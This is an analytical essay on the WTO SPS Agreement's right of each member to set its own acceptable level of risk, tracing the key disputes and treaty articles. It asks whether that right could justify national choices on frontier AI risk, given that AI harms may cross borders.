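# The right of each WTO member to set its own acceptable level of risk, and whether it supports national choices on frontier AI risk

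## The trade rule and the question it raises for AI

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the intergovernmental body that manages the rules of international trade. It replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, an older treaty system, in 1995 and has 166 members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Its members are bound by the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement, which governs national rules on food safety and animal health ("sanitary" measures) and on plant health ("phytosanitary" measures). Under this agreement each member decides for itself, subject to conditions, how much risk from food, pests and disease it will accept on its own territory. This might serve as a precedent for letting each country decide how much risk to accept from the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

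### Why food rules end up in trade disputes

A ban on a food additive closes a market to foreign producers who use it. Governments often have honest reasons for setting different rules. David Victor points out in *Risk Management and the World Trading System* that some nations want tight protection while others readily eat riskier food, and that a country free of a pest needs quarantines that would be pointless where the pest is already everywhere. But a government under pressure from its own farmers can also use a health rule to keep competitors out, and to an exporter the honest rule and the protectionist one look much the same. In a 1998 introduction to the agreement, reprinted in the casebook *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), the WTO Secretariat wrote that a health restriction without a real health reason is a very effective protectionist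 device, and that its technical complexity makes it hard to challenge.

The problem grew as governments cut tariffs. The WTO's *Standards and safety* says some people compare it to rocks on the seabed that appear when the tide goes down. Victor cites an estimate that non-tariff barriers affected half of American food imports in 1966 and nearly 90 per cent in 1986, the year governments opened the negotiations that produced the WTO. The old GATT rules offered little help, because their general exception for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" was brief and any GATT member could block the adoption of a ruling. Only one panel considered a dispute about food safety or animal and plant health in 47 years of GATT dispute settlement, whereas governments lodged ten such complaints in the first three years of the SPS Agreement.

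The negotiators could accept neither a single set of standards for every country nor complete freedom for each government, so the SPS Agreement is a compromise. A single set of standards would have pushed some countries to spend more on food safety than they wanted. It might also have pushed strict countries to relax their rules, which was what consumer groups in rich countries feared most. Complete freedom would have kept the protectionist loophole open. Under the agreement, each member chooses how much protection it wants, but the laws, bans, tests and limits it uses to provide that protection (its "SPS measures") must have a scientific basis and must not be disguised trade barriers. The agreement encourages members to use international standards, such as those of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the joint food-standards body of two United Nations agencies, but members may choose more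 protection than these provide. The WTO's appeal tribunal later described the result as a "delicate and carefully negotiated balance" between promoting trade and protecting human life and health.

The agreement's preamble lists better health in all member countries among its aims, but Victor considers trade the central purpose. The agreement's structure supports his view, since its detailed rules are mostly about when one country may restrict another's exports. Anyone who applies the rule to a different field is using a solution to that trade problem.

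### The tribunals, and why appeals have stopped

Only governments can bring a WTO dispute, and they must first try to settle it by consultation. If that fails, the complaining government can ask for a panel, the first-instance tribunal, normally made up of three experts chosen for the case. In a dispute about food or disease, the panel can ask scientists for advice. The panel's report becomes binding only when the members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt it, according to a University of Oslo glossary. Either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven people, three of whom sit on each case. A losing country normally receives a recommendation to bring its measure into line with the rules, which may mean repealing it or only changing how officials apply it.

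The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. Appointing a member requires consensus, so a single government can block it, and the United States has done so. The terms of two members expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one, according to *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear New Appeals* (2020). A year later there were none, according to *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry, METI. A losing government can still file an appeal, and WTO members do not adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. Because nobody is there to decide the appeal, the report has no binding force.

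On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 WTO members, for the 102nd time, to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States again refused (*Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). It complains that the Appellate Body departed from the WTO agreements by creating new rights and obligations, and it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

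WTO members still use the dispute settlement system. They filed 55 new cases during the paralysis, up to October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). In the article, the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system is not functioning, though she concedes that a judgment under appeal "goes into the void". Some members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead. Earlier in 2026, this interim arrangement had 61 parties and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO news item *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

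For the SPS Agreement, the damage is mostly to future cases. The Appellate Body rulings that Weiler and colleagues selected to teach the subject date from 1998, 2003 and 2008. In the earliest, EC–Hormones, the European Communities lost their ban on hormone-treated meat even though the Appellate Body upheld the right to choose a level of protection. That ruling is older than all 56 American examples. But a government that brings a new food case today cannot count on a final ruling.

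### How large a risk, and how much of it to accept

Suppose scientists in two countries agree that about one in a million servings of a soft raw-milk cheese puts somebody in hospital (the figure is invented). One government lets shops sell the cheese with a warning label, and the other bans it. Neither government has made a scientific mistake. They agree on the size of the risk but disagree on how much risk is worth taking for the cheese, so further testing would not settle their disagreement.

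Now suppose both governments would tolerate one hospital case per million servings, but scientists in the second country estimate the true rate at one in ten thousand. That government bans the cheese too. The effect on the exporter is the same, but in this case better evidence might resolve the dispute.

The SPS Agreement requires members to base their SPS measures on a *risk assessment*, which evaluates what harm could occur and how. Each member chooses its own degree of safety, which the agreement calls the *appropriate level of protection*. Many members call this the "acceptable level of risk", according to a note in the agreement. Both names describe the same choice, since a country that wants a higher level of protection accepts less risk.

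In EC–Hormones, the Appellate Body objected to the panel's division between measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it. The panel had treated risk assessment as a scientific examination of data and assigned social value judgments to a separate stage, which it called "risk management". The Appellate Body pointed out that this term appears nowhere in the agreement. It also thought the panel's idea of measurement was too narrow to the extent that it left out whatever laboratory methods cannot quantify. It said the risk to be evaluated includes the potential for harm "in the real world where people live and work and die".

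An assessment of the cheese may therefore consider how dairies make it in practice and whether inspectors catch the bad batches, as well as bacteria in a laboratory dish. Estimating the risk can thus involve judgments about human behaviour as well as science, but it remains separate from deciding whether to accept the risk. This matters for AI because much of the danger depends on what people do with a system and how well others guard against it.

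### From food to frontier AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* defines a general-purpose system as one that can perform many different tasks in different contexts. The two catastrophic possibilities at issue here are that people use such a system to carry out a biological or cyber attack, and that humans lose control of the system. Both are among the risks that more than 100 experts reviewed for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, places attacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

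There is no agreed figure for how likely these harms are. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that in 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That finding does not give a probability. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, Bengio and colleagues see substantial uncertainty about how much these capabilities add to the real-world danger, given the practical barriers to making such weapons. Even an agreed figure would not settle whether a government should accept the risk. Two countries could agree on the odds of a disaster and still differ, as with the cheese, over whether the medical or economic benefits justify the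 risk.

An argument from trade law to AI policy starts here. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Evidence can show how large a risk is, but it cannot settle how much risk a society should accept.
2. For food, pests and disease, the members of the WTO have agreed by treaty that each of them makes that choice for itself.
3. Frontier AI confronts each country with a choice of the same kind.
4. So each country may choose its own acceptable level of AI risk.

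The argument is by analogy, since the SPS Agreement covers measures on pests, diseases and substances in food and does not regulate frontier AI. It could offer an example of governments accepting one another's different attitudes to risk within a binding legal order. The example is somewhat persuasive because exporters had strong reasons to want uniform rules, yet the treaty does not require members to change their chosen level of protection. The Appellate Body called a member's power to set its own level "an important right" and an autonomous one, meaning that it is not an exception to a duty to follow international standards.

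Victor's work lends the analogy further support. He asks whether international rules can constrain national policy without making every country adopt the same standards, and finds that the SPS Agreement supports "a slightly positive answer". In his account, trade barriers came down while national standards remained diverse. A model that doesn't require full agreement is appealing for AI because governments find it hard to agree on common limits. But his evidence was thin, because only three SPS disputes had produced rulings when he wrote. The right is also conditional even for food, as the European Communities found when they lost the dispute over their hormone ban, so the analogy could support at most a conditional right for AI.

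The objection is that frontier AI may cause harm outside the country that accepts the risk. When a government lets shops sell raw-milk cheese, the people who may fall ill are mostly the people it governs, and they can vote it out. The SPS Agreement's definitions reflect this situation, since the level of protection a member chooses applies to people, animals and plants "within its territory".

Suppose a country accepts a small chance of catastrophe and permits the release of an AI system. Somebody could use the system to design a pathogen that causes an epidemic across continents, or to disable hospital computers in a country whose legislature would never have allowed the release. A system that escaped human control might also cause harm outside the country that licensed it. The people who suffer in these cases would have had no part in the decision, and they may have had little share in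 the benefits. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people other than those who made the choice, and lawyers use "transboundary harm" for damage in one country caused by activity in another.

The objection concerns who is entitled to accept a risk on whose behalf, so it would apply even if the risk were small or everyone agreed on its size. The cheese example didn't raise this question because the population that accepted the risk also ate the cheese. The objection applies less to some AI harms than to others. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice to users in the country that approved it, the harm falls mostly within that country, and the comparison with food seems much stronger.

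The conclusion that each country may choose for itself is also ambiguous. It covers both a country that accepts less AI risk than its neighbours and shuts a system out, and a country that accepts more and lets a company build and release one. All the SPS disputes Victor reviewed concerned rules that were stricter than an international standard or in areas where no standard existed. None concerned a country whose rules were too weak.

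## How a country sets its level of protection

The right to choose a level of protection comes from the SPS Agreement's preamble, Article 2.1, Article 3.3 and a definition in Annex A(5), each of which supplies a different part of the right.

### The treaty text

Under the preamble of the WTO agreement, no member should be "prevented from adopting or enforcing measures necessary to protect" life or health, as long as the measures do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a trade barrier. A later recital records the members' wish to harmonise their measures on the basis of international standards "without requiring Members to change their appropriate level of protection". A preamble creates no obligations, but tribunals use it to interpret the articles. They can infer from this recital that the members meant to harmonise their measures but not their levels of protection.

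Article 2.1 gives members the right to take SPS measures that are necessary to protect life or health, provided the measures are consistent with the rest of the agreement. The old GATT rules had only a general exception for such measures. However, Article 2.1 does not mention how much protection the measures may aim for.

Article 3.3 links measures to levels of protection where an international standard exists. Suppose the Codex Alimentarius Commission recommends a limit of 2 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of apples (an invented figure). A member has three options. It can copy the standard in full, and a tribunal will then presume that its measure is lawful unless a complaining country proves otherwise. It can adopt only some elements of the standard, without that presumption. Or it can decide that 2 milligrams leaves too much risk and set a limit of 0.5 milligrams. Article 3.3 permits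 the third option, a measure that results in "a higher level" of protection than the standard would achieve.

Under a footnote to Article 3.3, a member has a scientific justification for departing from an international standard if it examines the evidence and determines that the standard is "not sufficient to achieve its appropriate level" of protection. The member therefore judges the standard against its own level of protection. A measure stricter than the standard must still rest on a risk assessment.

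Article 3.3 expressly permits members to choose a higher level of protection than an international standard gives, but it contains no matching permission to choose a lower one. This matters for the AI argument because citing Article 3.3 for a right to accept more risk than the international norm goes beyond its wording. The missing permission doesn't make a laxer rule unlawful. The definition of the level of protection sets no minimum, and a country that allows 5 milligrams of the pesticide gives foreign apple growers little reason to complain.

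Annex A(5) defines the appropriate level of protection as the level "deemed appropriate by the Member establishing" the measure to protect life or health within its territory. This circular definition is useful because it leaves no outside test of whether a level is appropriate. The agreement places only light demands on the choice. Under Article 5.4, members "should" take into account the aim of minimising negative effects on trade when they set their level, whereas the firmer duties in the same article use "shall". Each member must also run an enquiry point, an office that answers reasonable questions from other members, including about how the member set its level.

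### A right, and whose right it is

The leading interpretation of Article 3.3 is in the WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), known as EC–Hormones. The panel in that dispute had treated the use of international standards as the general rule and Article 3.3 as an exception, which determined who had to prove what. On the panel's view, a complaining country needed to show only that a standard existed and that the other country's measure was not based on it. The defending country then had to justify the measure.

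The Appellate Body reversed this. Because the right is autonomous, a country that uses it is not claiming an exception. The complaining country must first present a case strong enough to win if unanswered. The panel had also read the duty to base measures on international standards as a duty to conform to them. The Appellate Body said that this would turn Codex recommendations into binding law, and that it could not lightly assume sovereign states had meant to accept the heavier of two possible obligations. It also said that a country's right to set its own level of protection is not "absolute or unqualified".

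Later in 1998, the Australia–Salmon dispute raised the separate question of whether a tribunal can tell a country what its level of protection is. Canada had challenged an Australian ban on imports of fresh, chilled or frozen salmon, which Australia defended as protection against fish diseases. Australia described its level of protection as "very conservative". It aimed to reduce risk to "very low levels", but expressly said it was not taking a zero-risk approach. However, the ban kept the salmon out altogether, and nobody disputed that this amounted to zero risk. The panel reasoned that a country's chosen level can be no stricter than the level its measure achieves, so it looked to the ban to determine Australia's level.

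The WTO Appellate Body rejected this approach. It said that the level of protection is an objective and the measure is an instrument for reaching it, so a government logically chooses the level first. It called that choice "a prerogative of the Member concerned" and said a tribunal may not replace a level the member has consistently expressed with one that the tribunal has deduced from the measure. The Appellate Body also accepted that a member may set its level at zero risk, though Australia had not done so.

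This deference did not necessarily help Australia. A complaining country can show that a measure breaks the agreement by pointing to an alternative that is reasonably available, restricts trade significantly less and still achieves the defending country's level. If Australia's level had been zero, hardly any scheme that let in raw salmon could have matched the ban. At "very low", some schemes might have been good enough, and a 1996 Australian government report listed five options, ranging from heat treatment to gutting the fish. A country that states a moderate level and then adopts an absolute ban is therefore easier to challenge.

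Australia lost on other grounds. It admitted bait herring and live ornamental fish, which the panel presumed to be at least as risky as the salmon. The Appellate Body upheld the finding that treating these fish differently from the salmon was arbitrary and resulted in a disguised restriction on trade. As in EC–Hormones, the tribunal let the defending country set its own level of protection but still ruled against the measure.

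### Stating a level in words

Members do not have to put a number on the risk they accept. Another dispute involving Australia shows this. New Zealand asked in 1999 for access to the Australian market for its apples, but Australia feared several pests, including fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. By the time of the WTO Appellate Body's *Australia–Apples* report (2010), Australia's stated level was a high level of protection "aimed at reducing risk to a very low level, but not to zero".

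The Appellate Body could use this stated level because "very low" was a rating on a scale. Australia's official risk analysis rated risks as negligible, very low, low, moderate, high or extreme. The stated level was therefore stricter than one that tolerated a low risk, but less strict than one that tolerated only a negligible risk. The ratings combined the likelihood that a pest would arrive and spread with the damage it would do. The Appellate Body accepted that the "risk" in an acceptable level of risk can include the consequences as well as the likelihood. A country may thus refuse a small chance of a disaster while accepting the same chance of a minor loss, a kind of distinction that a policy on catastrophic AI risk would need.

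The dispute over fire blight was about a difference of two steps on the scale. New Zealand proposed that Australia admit mature, symptom-free apples, and argued that the risk from them was negligible. Australia's analysis rated the same risk as low, one step above what Australia would accept. The panel's two experts described the chance that the bacteria would reach and infect Australian trees in phrases that included "extremely low", "very low", "rather low" and "rather exceptional". The panel also asked them whether New Zealand's proposal would achieve Australia's level of protection.

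The Appellate Body had reservations about that last question. Scientists can help a panel estimate a risk, but whether the estimate satisfies a country's chosen level is a legal question that the panel must answer itself. The panel had also not told the experts what Australia's level was. It had quoted plenty of testimony but made few findings of its own, so the Appellate Body could not say how large the risk was or whether New Zealand's alternative would have been sufficient. The Appellate Body reversed the panel on this point and left the issue undecided. Australia still lost the case, because the Appellate Body upheld the finding that its fire blight measures were not based on a proper risk assessment.

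A country may lawfully state its level of protection in words, but how useful that is depends on the scale that defines the words. A government that promised to keep the risk from frontier AI "very low" would have to publish a table like Australia's before anyone could test a measure against the promise.

A WTO member has the right to choose its level of protection, but it must state the level it chooses. The Appellate Body found this duty implicit in the agreement, because without a stated level no one could check whether a less restrictive measure would achieve that level. The member may state the level in words or numbers, but not so vaguely or equivocally that this check becomes impossible.

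If a member states no level, or only a vague one, a panel may work it out from the evidence, including the protection that the measure actually provides. Otherwise a government could escape review by not stating its level clearly. A panel should normally give weight to the member's own account of its level, particularly if the member specified the level before it adopted the measure, stated it precisely and has kept to it consistently. The panel need not accept an account that seems to have been prepared for the hearing.

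### Korea–Radionuclides: a number with two phrases attached

Expressing the level of protection as a number may not remove these difficulties, as the dispute between Japan and Korea over food from the area around the Fukushima nuclear plant shows.

After the accident in 2011, Korea required extra tests on Japanese food. It then banned certain fish, and in 2013 it banned 28 fishery products from eight Japanese prefectures and added further testing requirements. Japan complained to the WTO. In the proceedings Korea described its level of protection in terms that had three elements:

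- radioactivity in the food that Koreans eat should stay at the levels found in the ordinary environment, meaning the environment without a major nuclear accident;
- contamination should be "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle of radiation protection known as ALARA;
- the dose should be below 1 millisievert a year.

A millisievert measures the dose of radiation that a person receives. The ceiling of 1 millisievert a year came from Codex.

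Japan proposed a simpler rule. Korea would test Japanese food for caesium, the radioactive substance the plant had released in the greatest amount, and reject anything with more than 100 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram. Korea already used this limit for caesium, and it was ten times lower than the Codex guideline. Japan argued that food under the limit would also contain little strontium or plutonium. It calculated that Korean consumers would receive at most 0.8 millisieverts a year, or 0.94 in the worst case.

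The panel agreed for the period from 2013 onwards, for which it considered the data good enough. It found that the dose would stay below 1 millisievert, and would probably be much lower, even if Koreans ate only Japanese food. Before the accident, Japanese products made up 0.37 per cent of the Korean food market. Since 0.94 is less than 1, the panel concluded that testing for caesium would achieve Korea's level of protection and that Korea's bans and extra tests were stricter than necessary.

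In 2019, the WTO Appellate Body reversed that conclusion because the panel had accepted all three elements as Korea's level of protection but tested Japan's proposal against only one of them. It did not dispute the arithmetic. If, for example, Korea could hold the dose at 0.2 millisieverts (an invented figure) without unreasonable cost, a rule that let it rise to 0.94 would respect the 1-millisievert ceiling but fail the requirement to keep contamination as low as reasonably achievable. The panel had found that the real dose would probably be "significantly lower" than 1 millisievert, but this did not resolve the problem because the panel never compared that lower dose with the other two elements.

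According to the Appellate Body, the panel could have asked whether caesium testing satisfied every element of the level it had accepted. Alternatively, it could have found, with reasons, that some elements were not really part of Korea's level, for example because they were too imprecise, but it did neither.

The panel had some grounds for relying on the 1 millisievert limit. It had heard evidence that ALARA requires a process rather than a particular dose, and one expert said the process had no easily discernible end point. The panel had noticed a lack of evidence that Korea followed the principle before the dispute began. It also understood that international bodies had taken ALARA into account when they developed the limit, in which case the limit might already have reflected the principle Korea was adding to it. Japan argued that ALARA could not serve as a level of protection at all.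 The Appellate Body acknowledged that considerations like these might have been relevant, but the panel had drawn no conclusion from them. The Appellate Body expressed no view on whether Korea's level of protection could be defined solely as a dose below 1 millisievert, so its ruling is not a finding that Japanese fish were too dangerous for Korea.

The practical result was largely favorable to Korea. The Appellate Body has no power to send a case back to a panel for new findings, and Korea kept its restrictions in place, as Hongbum So's *Korea – Import Bans, and Testing and Certification Requirements for Radionuclides* (2020) records.

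The ruling gives weight to the country's own description of its level, as the right requires. But it also gives governments a reason to add open-ended phrases to that description, since the complaining country must show that its alternative satisfies each of them. The requirement of precision ought to limit this tactic, but only if panels apply it. AI policy would be especially prone to this problem because, without an agreed probability of catastrophe, a government would probably have to rely more heavily than Korea did on phrases such as "as low as reasonably achievable".

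### Four reasons to let each country choose

The negotiators did not write their reasons for national choice into the agreement. Those reasons were surely partly political, since few governments would have given up the power to decide what their citizens eat. But politics explains only why states kept this power. An argument for extending it from food to AI needs reasons why states should have it, and four are plausible.

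1. Values differ. As with the raw-milk cheese, people who agree about the size of a risk can disagree about whether to accept it. The Korean dispute contains another example. The most widely accepted model of radiation and cancer assumes that there is no dose below which harm can be ruled out. If so, science cannot supply a safe limit for a government to adopt, and a ceiling of 1 millisievert marks the point at which somebody decided that the remaining risk was tolerable. Citizens may also care about how a risk reaches them. The agreement itself recognises the "exceptional character" of health risks that people take voluntarily.

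2. Governments answer to the people who are exposed. In EC–Hormones, the Appellate Body referred to the "right and duty" of members to protect the life and health of their people. As with the cheese, the people who bear the cost of a limit that is too loose or too strict can vote the government out. They have no comparable hold over an international committee. This reason is stronger for democracies than for other states. It is also silent about foreign producers, who have no vote in the country that shuts them out, and this is a good part of why the agreement attaches conditions to the right.

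3. Benefits and circumstances differ. A cheap preservative is worth more in a country where many families have no refrigerator than in one where nearly all do. Local conditions vary as well. In the apples dispute, Australia pointed to its climate, its native plants and its freedom from certain diseases to explain why findings about apples in Japan did not settle the matter. These two kinds of difference do not support the same conclusion, however. Climate and native plants affect how large a risk is, so two countries with the same level of protection might need different measures. Only a difference in what people stand to gain or lose is a reason for the levels themselves to differ.

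4. Experts disagree. Australia's analysts rated the fire blight risk as low and New Zealand called it negligible, after years of study of a well-known plant disease. Where scientists cannot settle how large a risk is, someone has to decide how much caution the uncertainty calls for, and an international body would have no better evidence than a national one. Separate national decisions also mean that one body's mistake does not become everybody's mistake, and countries can learn from one another's results. Strictly speaking, this reason concerns the size of a risk more than its acceptability, so better evidence could weaken it. It supports a choice of level mainly when a government sets a stricter level because it distrusts the estimates.

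## The conditions on using the chosen level

A country that has chosen its level of protection must still justify the measure it uses to reach that level. Most of the SPS Agreement's conditions apply to that measure.

Suppose a mould on dried figs produces a toxin that causes cancer. An international standard limits the toxin, and people who regularly eat figs at that limit have a 1 in 100,000 lifetime risk of getting cancer from them. One importing country wants the risk to be no higher than 1 in 1,000,000. If ten million of its people eat figs regularly, the stricter level would reduce the number of cancers from about 100 to about 10. The country bans dried figs. An exporting country complains to the WTO that laboratories could instead test every batch and reject any with more than a tenth of the international limit, which would also bring the risk down to 1 in 1,000,000.

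The exporting country has to challenge the ban itself. It can't win by arguing that a risk level of 1 in 1,000,000 is too strict, because Article 3.3 lets a member aim for more protection than the standard gives.

### Scientific evidence and risk assessment

Article 2.2 of the SPS Agreement allows a member to apply an SPS measure "only to the extent necessary" to protect life or health. The measure must rest on scientific principles, and the member may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.1 also requires members to base their measures on a risk assessment.

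The two articles overlap. The legal scholar Gruszczynski writes in *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* that the Appellate Body presumes a measure without a proper risk assessment also breaches Article 2.2. A measure with a proper assessment could still breach Article 2.2 later, for instance if new data showed that the assessment's conclusions were plainly wrong.

The requirements for the assessment depend on the kind of risk. For toxins, additives and contaminants in food, the government must evaluate the "potential" for harm to health. For pests and diseases, it must evaluate the "likelihood" that they will enter and spread under each measure it might use, as well as the damage the pests or diseases would do. The Appellate Body has interpreted "potential" as possibility and "likelihood" as probability, so it requires more from an assessment of pests and diseases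 than from one of food risks. Gruszczynski sees no compelling reason for this difference, since both kinds of risk can threaten human life.

The country that banned the figs therefore has to show that the toxin can cause cancer and evaluate the potential for this at the amounts people eat. The Appellate Body has made several concessions to governments in this position:

- They may rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation.
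- They may express the risk in words or in numbers, and it need not reach any minimum size.
- They may follow a minority scientific opinion if it comes from "qualified and respected sources".
- They may present evidence that did not exist when they adopted the measure.

The Appellate Body has also said that panels should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act prudently where a risk is irreversible. The agreement does not direct panels to compare costs with benefits. The trade lawyer Charnovitz concludes in *The Supervision of Health and Biosafety Regulation by World Trade Rules* that a measure with an adequate risk assessment would not be unlawful merely because its costs exceeded its benefits.

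A government can still fail because its assessment is too general. Studies showing that the toxin causes cancer in rats would not be enough if nobody had examined the toxin in figs. Japan lost on this point when it restricted American apples to keep out fire blight, because it had not evaluated the risk from the fruit separately from other ways the disease might arrive. An assessment also fails if the only risk it finds is theoretical. Scientists can never prove that a food is absolutely safe, and the Appellate Body does not count this uncertainty as a risk. Charnovitz recounts that Australia's analysis in the salmon dispute gave too much weight to "unknown and uncertain elements".

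However good a risk assessment is, it must also support the measure. The Appellate Body requires a "rational or objective relationship" between the measure and the evidence. Japan had banned several kinds of fruit and nuts that might carry the codling moth. From 1987 it would admit them after quarantine and fumigation, but exporters had to test the treatment separately on each variety. In 1999 Japan lost a dispute with the United States over this requirement because it could not show that a treatment effective on one variety would be inadequate for another.

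The fig ban should pass these tests. The assessment finds a specific risk from a specific food, and the risk at the international limit is ten times what the country accepts, so the country has a rational basis for a measure stricter than the standard.

### Different levels for similar risks

Article 5.5 comes closest to regulating the level of protection itself, which is why Charnovitz calls it the most controversial rule in the agreement. To prove a breach, the complaining country must show that the other country seeks different levels of protection in comparable situations, that the difference is arbitrary or unjustifiable, and that the difference results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

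Suppose the same mould grows on walnuts. The importing country has many walnut farmers and no fig farmers, and it lets shops sell walnuts that carry a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000. The toxin and the illness are the same, so the situations are comparable. The government might argue that the difference is justified, perhaps because walnuts are a staple food with no cheap substitute. If the government has no good reason, the exporting country can point out that the strict level applies to a foreign product and the lenient one to a domestic product.

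Inconsistency alone is not a breach, and Charnovitz expected many cases to depend on whether it led to discrimination or disguised protection. In the salmon dispute, the Appellate Body inferred that it had from several signs. Australia treated salmon and bait herring very differently, and it lacked a proper risk assessment. A 1995 draft report would have tolerated salmon imports, but the government changed the recommendation in the final 1996 version. Australia also had no internal controls on salmon as strict as those at its border.

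Charnovitz finds this reasoning weak. Governments should be able to revise a draft, and an island may have good reasons for stricter controls at its border than within it. In his view, the Appellate Body mistook an incoherent policy for a protectionist one. His criticism of each individual sign is fair, but a tribunal will rarely have direct proof of a government's motives and may have little other evidence.

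A country that loses a case under Article 5.5 can comply by changing either level of protection. The importing country in the example could accept more risk from figs or demand more safety from its walnut farmers.

### A less restrictive way to reach the same level

The fig ban is most vulnerable under Article 5.6, which forbids measures that restrict trade more than the country's level of protection requires. As in the salmon dispute, the complaining country must show that a feasible alternative would achieve the same level of protection and restrict trade significantly less.

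Batch testing appears to qualify. If the laboratories exist and the tests are affordable, the importing country can admit the clean figs and still hold the risk at 1 in 1,000,000. It would have to lift its ban but could keep its level of protection, and the exporting country could not demand that it accept figs at the international limit.

The ban still fails, even though it eliminates the risk from figs and batch testing only reduces it, because the test is whether the alternative achieves the level the country chose. As with Australia's salmon, choosing a level of zero risk would have made the ban easier to defend under Article 5.6. But the government would then have had to explain under Article 5.5 why it wanted zero risk from foreign figs while tolerating a risk of 1 in 100,000 from its own walnuts.

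The importing country could also defend the ban by arguing that testing is not a workable alternative. The toxin might be concentrated in a few figs in each batch, so that samples often miss it, or a reliable test might cost more than the figs are worth. According to Charnovitz, a panel may not use the advice of scientific experts to devise an alternative for the complaining country.

Panels found breaches of Article 5.6 in two of the first three SPS disputes, and the Appellate Body reversed both findings. In February 2000, however, a panel found that the new salmon rules Australia had introduced after losing the original case breached Article 5.6. The panel listed options that Australia could have combined into an alternative achieving its level of protection, but did not identify a specific one. Charnovitz warned that complaints would become much easier to win if later panels did the same.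 The Appellate Body's 2019 ruling on Korea's food restrictions points the other way, because it required the panel to test Japan's alternative against every element of the level of protection the panel had accepted.

### Accepting another country's methods

Suppose an exporting country's farmers dry figs in heated sheds where mould cannot grow, so they see no need to test each batch. Under Article 4, the importing country must accept this system as equivalent if the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that it achieves the importing country's level of protection. The exporting country must also give inspectors reasonable access.

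The exporting country thus bears the burden of proof. If the exporter's evidence is weak, the importing country may refuse and insist on its own tests. It breaches Article 4 only if it refuses after the exporting country has proved its case.

WTO members rarely recognise each other's SPS measures as equivalent. *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (Delev and Greaves Siew, 2024) reports 36 equivalence decisions since 1995 and 11 formal notifications of recognition to the WTO's SPS Committee, eight of them from the United States. Both numbers are small for an organisation of the WTO's size, though governments may sometimes recognise each other's rules without notifying anyone. Members are still interested in equivalence, which came up in 57 of the 575 trade concerns they had raised in the committee. Developing countries brought 23 of those 57 against a developed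 country.

Delev and Greaves Siew put more weight on the structure of the obligation than on the common explanation that equivalence is too complicated and expensive to prove. The obligation in effect gives the importing country a conditional right to refuse. It covers individual measures, so a country need not recognise another's whole food-safety system. Members must consult about recognition agreements if asked, but they need not conclude any. A government that signs one may face requests for the same treatment from other countries that can offer similar proof, which is a reason not to sign. Recognition therefore depends on trust between regulators, such as Australia and New Zealand have built.

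This explanation is plausible, but the low count doesn't favor it over the explanation based on cost. Proof is expensive for exporting countries because the agreement requires them to supply it.

It is also unclear what level of risk the exporting country has to match. Suppose the importing country replaces its fig ban with batch testing, but its laboratories miss some bad batches, so the real risk is 1 in 500,000 rather than the stated level of 1 in 1,000,000. An exporting country with heated sheds also achieves 1 in 500,000. Joanne Scott, who wrote a commentary on the agreement, argues that the logic of the salmon ruling would allow the importing country to refuse the figs, because the exporting country has not reached the stated level. Delev and Greaves Siew think the exporting country need only do as well as the importing country's own measures, and they note that the SPS Committee agrees.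 Their reading seems better, because otherwise a government could keep foreign products out by setting a level that it did not achieve itself.

### When there is too little evidence

Sometimes a government has reason to worry about a product before scientists know enough for a proper risk assessment. Article 5.7 lets it act provisionally if it meets four conditions:

1. The scientific evidence is insufficient for an adequate risk assessment.
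2. The government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

Suppose chemists discovered the fig toxin only last year. Two small animal studies suggest that it is harmful, but nobody has measured how much of it figs contain. The importing country could ban figs now and commission a survey. It would lose the protection of Article 5.7 if it kept the ban for years without trying to learn more. The length of a reasonable period depends partly on how hard the information is to get. Gruszczynski thinks that the rules on consistency and on less restrictive alternatives still apply to provisional measures. If so, even a provisional ban would fail if batch testing could achieve the country's chosen level of protection.

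The hardest condition to apply is that the evidence must be insufficient. The Appellate Body distinguishes insufficient evidence from scientific uncertainty. If many studies of the toxin exist but leave some questions open, the government has to carry out an ordinary risk assessment, in which it may use cautious assumptions. Yet the Appellate Body has also said that a fair amount of evidence can be insufficient if it has not produced reliable or conclusive results. Gruszczynski points out that this is hard to distinguish from ordinary uncertainty. He quotes J. Martin Wagner, an early critic of the case law, who was concerned that Article 5.7 may not help when uncertainty persists long after scientists have identified a risk.

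A 2008 ruling made the provision easier to use. In *Standard of Review under the SPS Agreement after EC-Hormones II*, Du (2010) explains that the Appellate Body decided the sufficiency of evidence depends on the level of protection the country has chosen. Scientists might know enough about the fig toxin to estimate the risk at the international limit, but not at a tenth of it. The evidence would then be sufficient for a country that accepts a risk of 1 in 100,000 and might be insufficient for one that wants 1 in 1,000,000. The Appellate Body also accepted that new research can make old evidence insufficient. It rejected the panel's requirement that a "critical mass" of new evidence call the fundamentals of earlier knowledge into question.

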